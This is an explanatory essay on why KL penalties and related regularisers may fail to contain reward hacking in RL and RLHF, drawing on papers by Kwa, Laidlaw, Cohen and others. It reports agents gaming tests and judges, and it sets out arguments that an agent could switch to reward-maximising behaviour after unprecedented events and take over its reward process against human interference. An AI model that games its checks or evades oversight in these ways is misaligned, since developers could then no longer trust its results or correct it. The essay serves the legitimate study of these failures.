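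Theorem 3 extends the result from reward distributions to policies. It covers any setting where actions have deterministic effects and the reward depends only on the final state, as when a language model writes an answer and a reward model scores the finished text. If rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any M and ε, some policy has a mean proxy reward above M and a KL from the reference below ε. Such a policy can be built by multiplying the probability of every answer scoring above a threshold t by one factor and the probability of every other answer by another. With rewards like these, the sum Z in the tilting formula is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum, however large β is.

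Theorem 2 shows that if Q is light-tailed and KL(P||Q) is bounded, the mean of P is bounded and approaches the mean of Q as the KL goes to zero. For the true reward V, this means a policy very close to the reference earns about the same true reward. Kwa and colleagues combine the theorems to show that proxy reward can go to infinity while true reward ends up no higher than it started, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

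"Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster. In the example above, the agent behaves like the reference 99,999 times out of 100,000. For a constraint, though, the remaining case may matter a great deal, because its probability has risen ten-million-fold. Theorem 1 also applies to harm. If the cost of an answer is heavy-tailed under the reference, then policies with arbitrarily high expected cost exist within any positive KL budget, so a KL budget alone can't guarantee a ceiling on expected harm. The theorem still applies when KL is used to compare the states that two policies visit instead of their actions.

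### Why light-tailed, independent error is different

Theorem 4 gives the opposite result. Suppose X and V are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution. If π*(β) is the policy that maximises E[U] − β KL(π||reference), then

E[V] under π*(β) → ∞ as β → 0.

A weaker penalty therefore eventually brings as much true reward as one likes, even though the proxy is wrong.

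To see why, suppose the error X and the true reward V are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Tilting by exp(U/β), where U = X + V is the proxy reward, raises the means of X and V by 1/β each. Half the gain in proxy reward is error, but the other half is real and grows without limit as β falls. Extreme errors are so rare that a very high score most likely comes from a very good answer with a fairly large error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward isn't, a very high score most likely comes from an ordinary answer with an enormous error.

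Aouad and colleagues prove that when rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of a reference that ignores the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K). With σ = 1, a divergence of 0.00015 nats allows a gain of at most 0.017, compared with the gain of 20 at the same divergence in the heavy-tailed example.

Theorem 4 assumes that an optimal policy exists for every β. This holds when rewards have normal tails, but when they have an exponential tail, which is also light, Z is infinite for small enough β.

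Kwa and colleagues checked both predictions in simulations of best-of-n, with n up to 65,536. With normally distributed error, true reward rose over the whole range. When both the error and the true reward were heavy-tailed, true reward typically rose at first, then began to decline when n was between 100 and 1,000. With the most extreme error distribution they tried, it never rose significantly above zero.

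### What tests of reward models found

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored tens of thousands of texts, either made of random tokens or written by the chat model Llama 2. The smaller model's scores for random text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores were ambiguous for random text but looked approximately normal for Llama's answers. Approximately normal scores are light-tailed, which suggests that the error in them is light-tailed too, but doesn't prove it.

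Random sampling seldom finds extremes, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only about 2.6 above an ordinary answer, and its log-probability under Llama 2 was −1,339.7. An agent that gave this answer 1 per cent of the time and otherwise copied Llama 2 would have a KL of

0.01 × (1,339.7 + ln 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats,

and would gain only about 0.026 in reward. That is a terrible bargain for the agent, and simply favouring Llama's better ordinary answers would gain far more at the same KL. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible token sequences, so it can't rule out far higher scores elsewhere.

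These results leave the over-optimisation curves unexplained. If reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward, gold reward should keep rising. Kwa and colleagues think independence is the assumption that fails, and they give an example of how. Let V be normal with variance 1, and let the proxy have a normal error with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest proxy scores now go almost entirely to mediocre answers, because only those can have a large error, and the average true reward of the top-scoring answers never goes far above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the shape of the normal tail pulls it up to 1.)

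Gao and colleagues describe a more realistic form of dependence. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and an agent optimising for it will write answers so long that quality suffers. They attribute most of the decline in gold reward to failures of this kind, where the agent's answers no longer resemble the data that the reward model learned from.

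Kwa and colleagues also produced the heavy-tailed failure deliberately in a 1-billion-parameter language model. They trained it with PPO on a reward model's score plus an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the penalty to target a KL divergence of 0.5. The model first wrote reasonable text that somewhat overused "the", and later wrote almost nothing but "the", with a proxy reward above one billion.

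In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues raised a reward model's scores to powers as high as 10, keeping their signs. This preserves the ranking of answers but stretches the extremes, so that at a power of 8 a score of 3 becomes 6,561 while a score of 1 stays at 1. During training with a KL penalty, the score from a separate, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Checking that a reward model ranks answers correctly therefore doesn't establish that a KL penalty will contain its errors. In a second experiment, a token-level attack produced extreme scores by exploiting the reward model's own vulnerabilities. Again, the training reward tracked the stronger model's score less well under a KL penalty than under one based on Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. Zhang and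 colleagues acknowledge, though, that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

Even with heavy-tailed error, training need not end in catastrophic Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only one family of high-scoring policies. Under a KL penalty, they think it more likely that proxy reward and KL both grow without limit, and true reward might grow as well. They are more pessimistic about a hard KL cap, or a penalty that adjusts automatically to keep KL at a fixed target. Based on a toy model, they conjecture that once rare extreme errors supply most of the proxy reward, an agent at its KL cap gains more by making those errors more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

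### Pass-or-fail rewards

A limit on the reward for each answer rules out catastrophic Goodhart. If every score lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy 0.00015 nats from the reference gains less than 0.01. The limit has to apply to each answer separately. Kwa and colleagues show that capping only the average makes the problem worse when rewards are heavy-tailed, because the agent can reach the cap with almost no KL divergence from the reference and then gains nothing by improving anything else. They also warn that clipping can introduce errors. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would be penalised no more for a huge loss than for a moderate one.

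Even with a bounded reward, the agent in the running example edits the tests 69 per cent of the time at β = 0.1. The verifiable rewards now common in training on mathematics and code are also usually bounded, since an answer either passes or fails.

When the reward is bounded, the trainer knows the largest advantage any violation can bring. If scores span a range B, the optimal policy makes any event at most exp(B/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. With pass-or-fail rewards and β = 0.44, that factor is 9.7, so an action with a reference probability of 0.0001 stays below 0.001 whatever mistakes the checker makes. With an unbounded reward, no β gives such a guarantee.

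The same factor also limits honest success. The reference repairs the hard bug from the previous section 1 per cent of the time. At β = 0.44, the optimal agent would raise that to only about 9 per cent, too small an improvement for most developers to accept.

The training algorithm may also change the size of the reward. GRPO standardises rewards by subtracting the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt and dividing by the group's standard deviation (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*). If one answer in eight passes, the gap between passing and failing grows from 1 to about 3. A β chosen for the raw scores would then be only about a third as strong as intended.

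*GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models, derives the same ratio rule as GX-Chen and colleagues. By that rule, if training reaches the exact optimum for a pass-or-fail reward, honest success on a given prompt rises steadily as β falls, towards the honest share of passes under the reference. Over-optimisation therefore shouldn't make honest success rise and then fall. Where the reference produces more gamed passes than honest ones, most passes at the optimum will also be gamed.

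In practice, bounded feedback can still lead to a collapse in accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. A small language model, which was given the right answer, graded each response's correctness from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. In these experiments, models learned to get undeserved high grades by using excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags. Under a graded score, a gamed answer can score higher than an honest one, and without a penalty nothing preserves the reference policy's tendency to give the honest one.

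With the judge, the KL penalty raised accuracy substantially, to 55.5 per cent. When an exact rule-based checker replaced the judge, accuracy was almost the same with the penalty (72.4 per cent) as without it (72.9 per cent). For a smaller model, the penalty lowered accuracy under the exact checker from 52.1 to 44.2 per cent. These results support the decision to drop the penalty when the checker is reliable, but a developer may not know whether it is. Some of the benefit under the judge might also have come from stopping early, because accuracy without a penalty peaked early in the run.

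Raychev and colleagues found over-optimisation even when the feedback was only a choice between two stories. They used online DPO, which trains directly on such choices and compares the agent with a fixed reference in its loss. With one 4-billion-parameter judge, the agent's rating from a larger gold judge peaked at 803 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, then fell to 501 by step 460. People might rate the later stories differently, because the gold judge is itself a learned model and matched readers' votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs of human-written stories.

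Without a penalty, the ratio rule no longer applies to a pass-or-fail run. Every policy that always passes then scores equally well on the proxy, including one that edits the tests every time. Which of these policies the agent learns depends on what it happens to sample and on how each update changes its behaviour on other prompts.

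## Do other distances or explicit cost limits hold better than KL?

A large enough reward outweighs any fixed KL penalty, and even a small KL budget can let a rare action become common. Researchers have also tried other measures of distance from the reference and direct limits on harm. Several of these alternatives restrict rare actions more tightly than KL does, but they either leave the agent little room to improve or require designers to know more about what could go wrong.

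### Total variation

A limit of c on total variation distance stops any event's probability from rising by more than c, but rare events can still become much more common. If c = 0.05 and the reference edits the tests 0.01 per cent of the time, the agent could edit them up to 5.01 per cent of the time, about 500 times as often. Even if the reference never edits the tests, the agent could do so 5 per cent of the time.

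A theorem by Cohen and colleagues shows that a reward-maximising agent will use its allowance in this way. If a policy has the highest expected reward within a total variation limit, any action it takes more often than the reference does must lead to the highest achievable reward. If the policy had instead raised the probability of a worse action, moving a little of that probability to the best action would increase the expected reward without increasing the distance from the reference, so the original policy couldn't have been the best one.

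The theorem holds even when the reference copies the trusted policy perfectly. Designers limit the distance from the reference because they suspect that the highest-scoring behaviour is bad, but under a total variation limit all the added probability goes to that behaviour. KL divergence penalises each further increase in the probability of one unlikely behaviour more heavily, so some of the added probability goes to other high-scoring behaviours.

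### Quantilisation

Another approach, called quantilisation, caps how many times more likely any action can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her motivating example, an agent built to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser ranks the reference's possible actions by reward and keeps the best ones, up to a total reference probability of q. It then samples from these in the proportions the reference gives them. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any cost that is never negative,

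expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the reference.

In the running example with q = 0.01, the top 1 per cent of the reference's behaviour includes all of its edits to the tests. Those edits make up 0.0001 of the reference's behaviour, so the quantiliser edits the tests 0.0001/0.01, or 1 per cent, of the time, which is 100 times the reference's rate. The size of the reward doesn't matter, because the quantiliser uses only the ranking. Its KL divergence from the reference is ln(100), or 4.61 nats. An agent constrained only to stay within that KL divergence could edit the tests 57 per cent of the time.

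The bound also holds for heavy-tailed costs, provided the expected cost under the reference is finite. A limit on KL gives no bound for such costs. Best-of-n sampling has a similar property, because it makes any answer at most n times as likely as under the reference.

The cap also limits good behaviour. If the reference solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 solves it at most once in 100. Long episodes are a more serious problem. An agent that quantilises each of 1,000 decisions separately at q = 0.01 is almost certain to edit the tests at least once. Quantilising whole episodes multiplies the reference's risk by at most 100, but the reference already has a 9.5 per cent chance of an edit per episode, so the bound exceeds 100 per cent and rules nothing out. The bound is useful only if the reference's risk over a whole episode is well below q.

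### Comparing the states that agents reach

Distances between action probabilities can miss slow drift. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of an agent that doses insulin for a simulated diabetes patient. The proxy reward favours spending less on insulin, so the agent becomes slightly more likely to give a slightly smaller dose. At each step its choices resemble the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose typically ends up far outside the healthy range.

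They prove that this can happen with almost any penalty on average divergence between actions. In a simplified version of their construction, an agent starts in a good state and can slip into a bad one that it never leaves. The reference slips with probability 0.01 at each step, and a second policy with probability 0.02. In the good state, the two policies differ by only 0.004 nats per step. But with a discount factor of 0.99, which gives each step 1 per cent less weight than the one before, the share of time spent in the bad state is about a half for the reference and two thirds for the second policy. If the proxy reward favours the bad state, the second policy can earn more penalised reward than the reference but less true reward.

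If the probability of slipping shrinks as the horizon grows, the average divergence can become arbitrarily small while the shift in states stays almost the same. The sum of the divergence over the episode doesn't vanish in the same way, which is another reason to watch total KL, as Cohen and colleagues advise.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of the state-action pairs it visits, with later steps discounted. They show that the two kinds of distance are equal for a chatbot that writes a single answer to each prompt, but they expect the choice between them to matter for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

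#### What correlation can guarantee

Their guarantee starts from a definition of a reasonable proxy. Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy, let J and J̃ be a policy's expected true and proxy rewards, and let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the two rewards over the state-action pairs that the reference ρ visits. The proxy is r-correlated if r is positive and

E[ (R̃ − J̃(ρ))/σ̃ × (R − J(ρ))/σ ] = r,

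where the average runs over the reference's state-action pairs. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Nothing in the definition restricts the proxy on pairs that the reference never visits.

In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. An agent that maximises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so the highway flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. This fits Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, in which optimising a correlated proxy leaves true reward lower than the reference policy's.

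Their main theorem says that for any policy π that visits only state-action pairs the reference also visits,

(J(π) − J(ρ))/σ ≥ (1/r) × [ (J̃(π) − J̃(ρ))/σ̃ − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. It equals the average, over the state-action pairs the agent visits, of the agent's probability of the pair divided by the reference's, minus 1. The theorem suggests training on the proxy reward minus a penalty of σ̃√(1 − r²)·√χ², so a better-correlated proxy needs a weaker penalty.

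The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can shift that mean by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so any gain in proxy reward beyond this must reflect a gain in true reward. For example, if r is 0.8, χ² is 0.25 and the proxy has risen by 0.4 standard deviations, the true reward has risen by at least 0.125 standard deviations. With r at 0.5 and the other values unchanged, the bound is negative and does not guarantee any improvement.

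Even with a good proxy, the bound may not be positive for any policy. Laidlaw and colleagues construct such cases for every r between 0 and 1. In those cases the reference policy maximises the bound, so the agent does no better or worse than the reference.

Chi-squared divergence is much stricter than KL about rare actions, because it grows in proportion to the probability ratio, while KL grows only with the ratio's logarithm. A policy that edits the tests half the time has a KL of 3.91 nats but a χ² of about 2,500. A χ² limit of 1 keeps edits to about 1 per cent, whereas a KL limit of 1 nat allows 15.5 per cent.

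The theorem's guarantee covers average true reward, however, and a policy can violate a prohibition more often while that average improves. Suppose the true reward for ordinary answers has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy matches it perfectly. For edits to the tests, the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is −10. The correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy is still 0.994, because that policy so rarely edits the tests. Training could make edits several times as common and still satisfy the theorem, as long as better ordinary answers made up for the loss.

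#### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea with five random seeds per setting. Besides the traffic and insulin tasks, they used a simulated pandemic in which the agent sets lockdown levels and the proxy ignores political costs, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. They also tested RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one in place of the true reward. The table gives the median true reward for each method at its best penalty strength (higher is better). Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

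| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

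Without a penalty, the agent did far worse than the reference on every task. On the insulin task, both action-level penalties greatly reduced this gap, but the agent still did slightly worse than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues report that agents trained with these penalties also failed to improve on the reference in the pandemic task. Their figures show a gain of 0.06 on that task for KL on actions, but that is no larger than the standard deviation across seeds.

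Agents trained with the occupancy penalties beat the reference policy on all four tasks where those penalties differ from action penalties. On the insulin task, the χ² version closed about 86 per cent of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained directly on true reward, but on the pandemic task it closed about 11 per cent.

Switching from actions to occupancy seems to matter more than switching from KL to χ². In RLHF, χ² leads KL by less than the spread of the KL results across seeds. When the penalties compared only the states visited, KL did better than χ² on the pandemic task (−10.24 against −10.68). The same state-only KL penalty was unreliable on the traffic task, where the standard deviation was 22.6 around a median of −1.34, so at least one of the five runs must have gone badly wrong.

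### Preparing for the worst true reward

All these results depend on choosing the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer normally can't measure. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) raise this problem in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They propose instead training the policy to maximise its worst-case expected reward over all possible true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy.

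That sounds hard to compute, but the worst case has a formula. Let P be the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, and let E[P] be its average under the agent. If the true reward is on the same scale, the lowest possible gain over the reference is

r E[P] − √(1 − r²) × √( χ² − E[P]² ).

The agent's shift away from the reference has a squared size of χ², of which E[P]² comes from the part that raises the proxy. A fraction r of the proxy gain carries over to the true reward, but in the worst case the rest of the shift lowers the true reward. In the earlier example, with r = 0.8, χ² = 0.25 and E[P] = 0.4, this calculation guarantees a gain of at least 0.14 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.125 from the original theorem.

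Liu and colleagues also found a weakness in the original method. No simple formula gives the ratio between two occupancy measures in a complex environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it with a discriminator, a second network trained to classify whether a state-action pair came from the agent or the reference. The discriminator received only a few updates per round of training. It fitted the data poorly, and agents still visited pairs that the reference rarely or never visited. Training it for longer reduced those visits substantially. On the pandemic and insulin tasks, though, its outputs stayed small throughout, and the researchers could not rule out that it was missing rare events. The penalty is therefore least reliable on unfamiliar states, where it is most needed.

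On the same five tasks, the new method had better worst-case returns than the original and remained competitive on true reward. The worst-case comparison favours the new method, which was trained to maximise the quantity used to score each agent. The comparison also excludes trajectories that reach state-action pairs the reference never visits, where the worst case has no lower limit; their frequency is reported separately. A fairer test sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlation levels for the traffic and pandemic tasks. Over a wide range of levels, the new method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance.

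Users still have to choose r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to pick it.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. This rules out implausible worst cases and shows which features the agent is most likely to exploit. Its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on a feature that the researchers had left out of training, a common flaw in real reward functions.

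### Limiting the harm itself

If designers can detect a particular harm, they don't have to rely on distance at all. A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent a second signal, a cost, and asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most ε. The usual method is to maximise

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − ε),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a price on harm that changes during training. It rises while the measured cost is above ε and falls when the cost is below. Safe RLHF applies this scheme to language models, using a cost model trained on people's judgements of which answers are harmful.

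In the running example, suppose each edit to the tests has a cost of 1 and the ceiling is 0.001 edits per decision. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, λ has to reach 0.77 to keep edits at that ceiling. If editing earned 3 more than any other action, rather than 1 more, λ would have to reach 2.77. The trainer doesn't need to know the required value in advance, because λ keeps rising until the measured rate of edits drops below the ceiling.

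A cost limit also leaves the rest of the agent's behaviour free to change. On the hard bug from earlier, the reference policy repairs the bug 1 per cent of the time and edits the tests instead 0.01 per cent of the time. The next table shows how often the agent could repair it under each limit, when the limit is just tight enough to keep test edits at or below 0.1 per cent whatever the reward.

| Limit | Setting that keeps edits at or below 0.1% | Highest possible repair rate |
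|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0009 | 1.1% |
| KL budget | 0.0014 nats | 1.6% |
| Chi-squared | 0.0081 | 1.9% |
| Quantiliser | q = 0.1 | 10% |
| Cost limit | 0.001 edits per decision | no limit |

The distance limits can't distinguish edits from repairs, so they restrict both. With the cost limit and a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal agent repairs the bug more than 99 per cent of the time.

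An explicit cost limit requires someone to name the harm, detect it and decide how much is acceptable. Regularising toward a reference policy requires none of this, and it also discourages unusual behaviour that nobody thought to list. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained RL merely replaces the problem of designing a reward with that of specifying constraints and their weights. An agent can also exploit errors in a learned cost model, just as it can in a reward model.

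A model that learns from a cost signal also usually causes some of the harm during training. That is acceptable if the harm is editing tests in a sandbox, but not if it must never happen even once. The penalty weight λ also has no effect on later training that omits the cost.

The training procedure can be unstable too. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that results depend heavily on how fast λ changes, and that the usual method guarantees little about the policies it produces along the way. Their alternative first calculates an improved distribution over actions and then trains the network to match it by supervised learning. The improved distribution is

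new(a|s) = old(a|s) × exp( (Q_r − λQ_c)/η ) / Z,

where Q_r and Q_c are the future reward and cost expected after taking action a in state s. This is the tilting formula from earlier, with η in place of β and a charge for harm. A separate calculation, which has a unique solution in most cases, finds the values of λ and η that satisfy both the cost ceiling and a hard limit on KL. It works only if some distribution within the KL limit also meets the ceiling. On simulated robotics tasks, Liu, Cen and colleagues report more stable training and fewer violations than with earlier methods.

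The KL limit in that method only restricts each update, so a trainer who wants to keep the agent close to its starting behaviour can add a penalty for departing from a fixed reference. This helps when the detector has gaps. Suppose the detector misses one kind of edit that makes up a tenth of the reference's edits. With only the cost limit, the optimal agent makes that kind of edit every time, and its measured cost is zero. A KL penalty of β = 0.1 reduces the rate to about 18 per cent, and β = 0.43 reduces it to about 0.01 per cent. But at β = 0.43 the agent can repair the hard bug only about 9 per cent of the time, so the stronger penalty loses most of the benefit of the cost limit. These figures also assume that the reference rarely makes the undetected edits, which is harder to count on when the reference only imitates the people whose conduct is acceptable.

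## What if the reference policy only imitates the people we trust?

In the running example, the programmer has never edited the tests, but the clone that serves as the reference policy does so once in 10,000 decisions. The limits discussed so far keep an agent close to the clone, but designers want it close to the programmer. Cohen and colleagues study this gap in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025). They argue that even an ideal imitator leaves an agent a lot of room to misbehave in new situations, and that more training data barely reduces that room.

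### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Training an imitator makes KL(trusted||imitator) small, and a KL budget makes KL(agent||imitator) small. As an earlier example showed, KL(agent||trusted) can still be infinite. The general proof takes two lines:

Suppose the trusted policy never takes a certain action, but the agent and the imitator each take it with probability ε/2, where 0 < ε ≤ 1.

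Then KL(agent||imitator) = 0 and KL(trusted||imitator) = −ln(1 − ε/2) < ε, but KL(agent||trusted) = ∞.

This would matter little if good imitators gave forbidden actions only negligible probabilities. Whether they do depends on how familiar the situation is.

### What an imitator predicts in a new situation

Cohen and colleagues analyse a Bayesian imitator. It starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight. After every recorded action, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Its prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions.

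Such an imitator predicts the demonstrator very well. Suppose one candidate matches the demonstrator exactly and starts with weight w. The imitator's probability for any sequence of actions is then at least w times the demonstrator's, so KL(trusted||imitator), summed over the demonstrator's whole life, is at most ln(1/w). With w = 1/1,000, the total is under 7 nats. Like any cloning loss, though, this total is weak evidence about how the imitator treats actions the demonstrator avoids or situations the demonstrator never meets.

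The counting formula behind the running example is a simple case of Bayesian imitation, in which every split of probability between the available actions starts out equally likely. The clone was trained on 9,998 repairs in the familiar state, and it gives edits a probability of 1/10,000 there. In a state the programmer never visited, with the same two options, the formula gives edits a probability of (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or one half. The programmer would refuse to edit the tests in either state, but an agent that always edits them uses 9.21 nats per decision in the familiar state and only 0.69 in the new one.

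That clone learns about each state separately. A better imitator would apply what it learned in one state to others, and how far it could do so depends on which models of the demonstrator it initially treats as plausible. Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, the broadest option available, which includes every predictor that a computer program can express. It formalises Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, by giving a program n bits long a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A program 10 bits longer than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

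The complexity of something, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognises it. An event is a set of possible histories, such as all those in which the test runner has just crashed. An event is unprecedented if it has not happened before. The histories can include the agent's own actions, and one of the paper's examples is the event that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House.

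### A program that waits

The main theorem concerns an agent that maximises some utility U, such as total reward, over a fixed number of steps. Let V* be the highest expected utility available according to the agent's Bayesian model of its environment, and let v be any number below V*. When an unprecedented event E occurs, there is a policy π with expected utility above v and

KL(π||imitator) < Δ ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(c) + d.

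Here c is v times the probability that the Bayesian model assigned to the history so far, and d is a constant. The divergence covers the rest of the agent's life, under whichever observations make the divergence largest.

The proof builds π from programs already among the imitator's candidates. For any program s that predicts the demonstrator, there is a second program that does the same as s until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. In the running example, s might be "repairs the code", and the second program "repairs the code until the test runner crashes, then does whatever scores highest".

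The new program is at most Δ bits longer than s, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of s. The demonstrations, 9,998 recorded repairs, can't change this ratio because the two programs make identical predictions until E happens.

Every candidate has a modified version of this kind, and together these versions hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's weight. When E happens, they all predict the reward-maximising policy π. The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it. The logarithm of the ratio of π's probability to the imitator's is at most Δ ln 2, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

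The printed theorem divides Δ by log 2, but the last step of the proof multiplies Δ by ln 2 when the divergence is in nats. The printed bound is still true, but it is about twice as large as necessary. For 100 extra bits, the proof gives a bound of about 69 nats and the printed formula gives about 144. The two versions agree if the logarithms are base 2.

An agent whose budget covers Δ ln 2 need not adopt π itself, but the best policy within its budget must be worth more than v. The theorem doesn't show that such a policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues base that claim on earlier arguments that an agent could secure near-maximal reward indefinitely by taking control of the process that determines its reward and preventing people from interfering. They consider a setting where only unsafe strategies like this reach near-maximal reward and the agent is capable enough to find them. If safe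 strategies could earn nearly as much, the theorem would be less worrying.

A careful imitator should leave some probability on surprising behaviour, because people do sometimes behave differently when something new happens, and records from before the event contain no evidence about what they will do after it. This is harmless when the imitator only predicts, because a sample from it will hardly ever follow one of the strange programs. But an RL agent searches for whatever earns reward, and it can make an unlikely continuation its standard behaviour. In the paper's summary, regularising to a Bayesian imitator amounts to the instruction "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do".

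### How large a budget does this take?

The complexity of U is small if the agent just adds up its rewards. Cohen and colleagues describe d as the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. They find K(c) harder to interpret. The number c determines when the search stops, and because v is adjustable, c can be a fairly round number. Even if the history had a probability of 2 to the power of minus one billion, about 30 bits would give the size of the exponent, and about 7 more would bring v within 1 per cent of the optimum.

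Suppose the complete addition takes 1,000 bytes of code, or 8,000 bits, which makes the bound about 5,545 nats. A lifetime budget of 20 nats is only about 29 bits, less than four bytes, so the theorem does not show that an agent with this budget could switch to near-optimal behaviour with certainty. Cohen and colleagues conclude that preventing near-maximal reward requires a fairly tight lifetime limit, not that every limit would fail.

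A per-token limit may cover the whole 5,545 nats, because at 0.01 nats per token an agent that writes a million tokens has 10,000 nats to use. The agent could imitate the reference exactly until a suitable event occurred, using none of those nats, and then use them all on the switch.

An agent can also switch with a probability below one. When E happens, it could randomly choose to follow π with probability q and the imitator otherwise, and the KL would be at most q times as large. If the switch takes 100 bits, a budget of 10 nats allows the switch about one time in seven. If it takes 8,000 bits, a budget of 20 nats still allows it about once in 277, which would be far too often for a sufficiently bad outcome.

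The theorem concerns hard budgets, but the same reasoning applies to a KL penalty. The agent incurs the divergence once but can keep collecting the extra reward for as long as it runs. At β = 0.1, a switch of 5,545 nats incurs a penalty of about 555 units of reward. An agent that gained an extra 0.01 per step would offset the penalty in about 55,000 steps.

### Why more demonstrations barely help

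With more demonstrations, fewer events are unprecedented. For example, once the imitator has learned what the programmer does when the test runner crashes, programs that wait for a crash before misbehaving lose their weight. We might then expect the remaining unprecedented events to be complicated, with a large K(E), which would make a larger KL budget safe.

Cohen and colleagues show that this happens extremely slowly. They prove in Proposition 2 that, in any environment, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur at time t eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One such function is the logarithm of the logarithm of t, which is only about 3 when t is a billion.

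The unprecedented event in the proof can be the history reaching a certain length, with no crash or other mishap, because no earlier history has reached step T. Most numbers near a billion take about 30 bits to specify, but a billion itself is much easier to describe, and so are some far larger numbers. However long the demonstrations run, there is always a later step whose number has a short description.

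The proposition may have limited practical relevance, since the next very simple number might come long after the agent's life ends, but the agent doesn't need an especially simple number. Specifying any step up to the billionth takes 30 bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends, or a little over 21 nats. That is a very small part of the total in the 1,000-byte example.

Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which constantly meet unprecedented road conditions even though their developers have enormous datasets. They conclude that developers should not aim for ideal Bayesian imitation when the imitator will be the reference policy for a goal-directed agent.

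### The silent teacher

General reward maximisers may need long programs, but some bad behaviour is very simple. In the teacher experiment described earlier, for example, agents learned to say nothing. Cohen and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether an agent can use a KL budget to redirect a real language model towards behaviour that its demonstrators would almost never show.

Mixtral was both the student and the reference policy, and a small classifier called DistilBERT rewarded the agent separately for each of the student's replies. Because a conversation was limited to 256 tokens and later rewards counted as much as early ones, short exchanges had an advantage. For example, if an ordinary exchange takes 50 tokens and scores 0.9, five fit into a conversation, for a total reward of 4.5. If a silent exchange takes 8 tokens and scores 0.5, 32 fit, for a total of 16.

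The agent's network chose how much of its remaining budget to use on each token. It then mixed the reference's probabilities with its own adjusted ones in the proportion that gave the chosen divergence. The researchers trained each agent with PPO for 6 million steps and raised the budget gradually from zero over the first 3 million.

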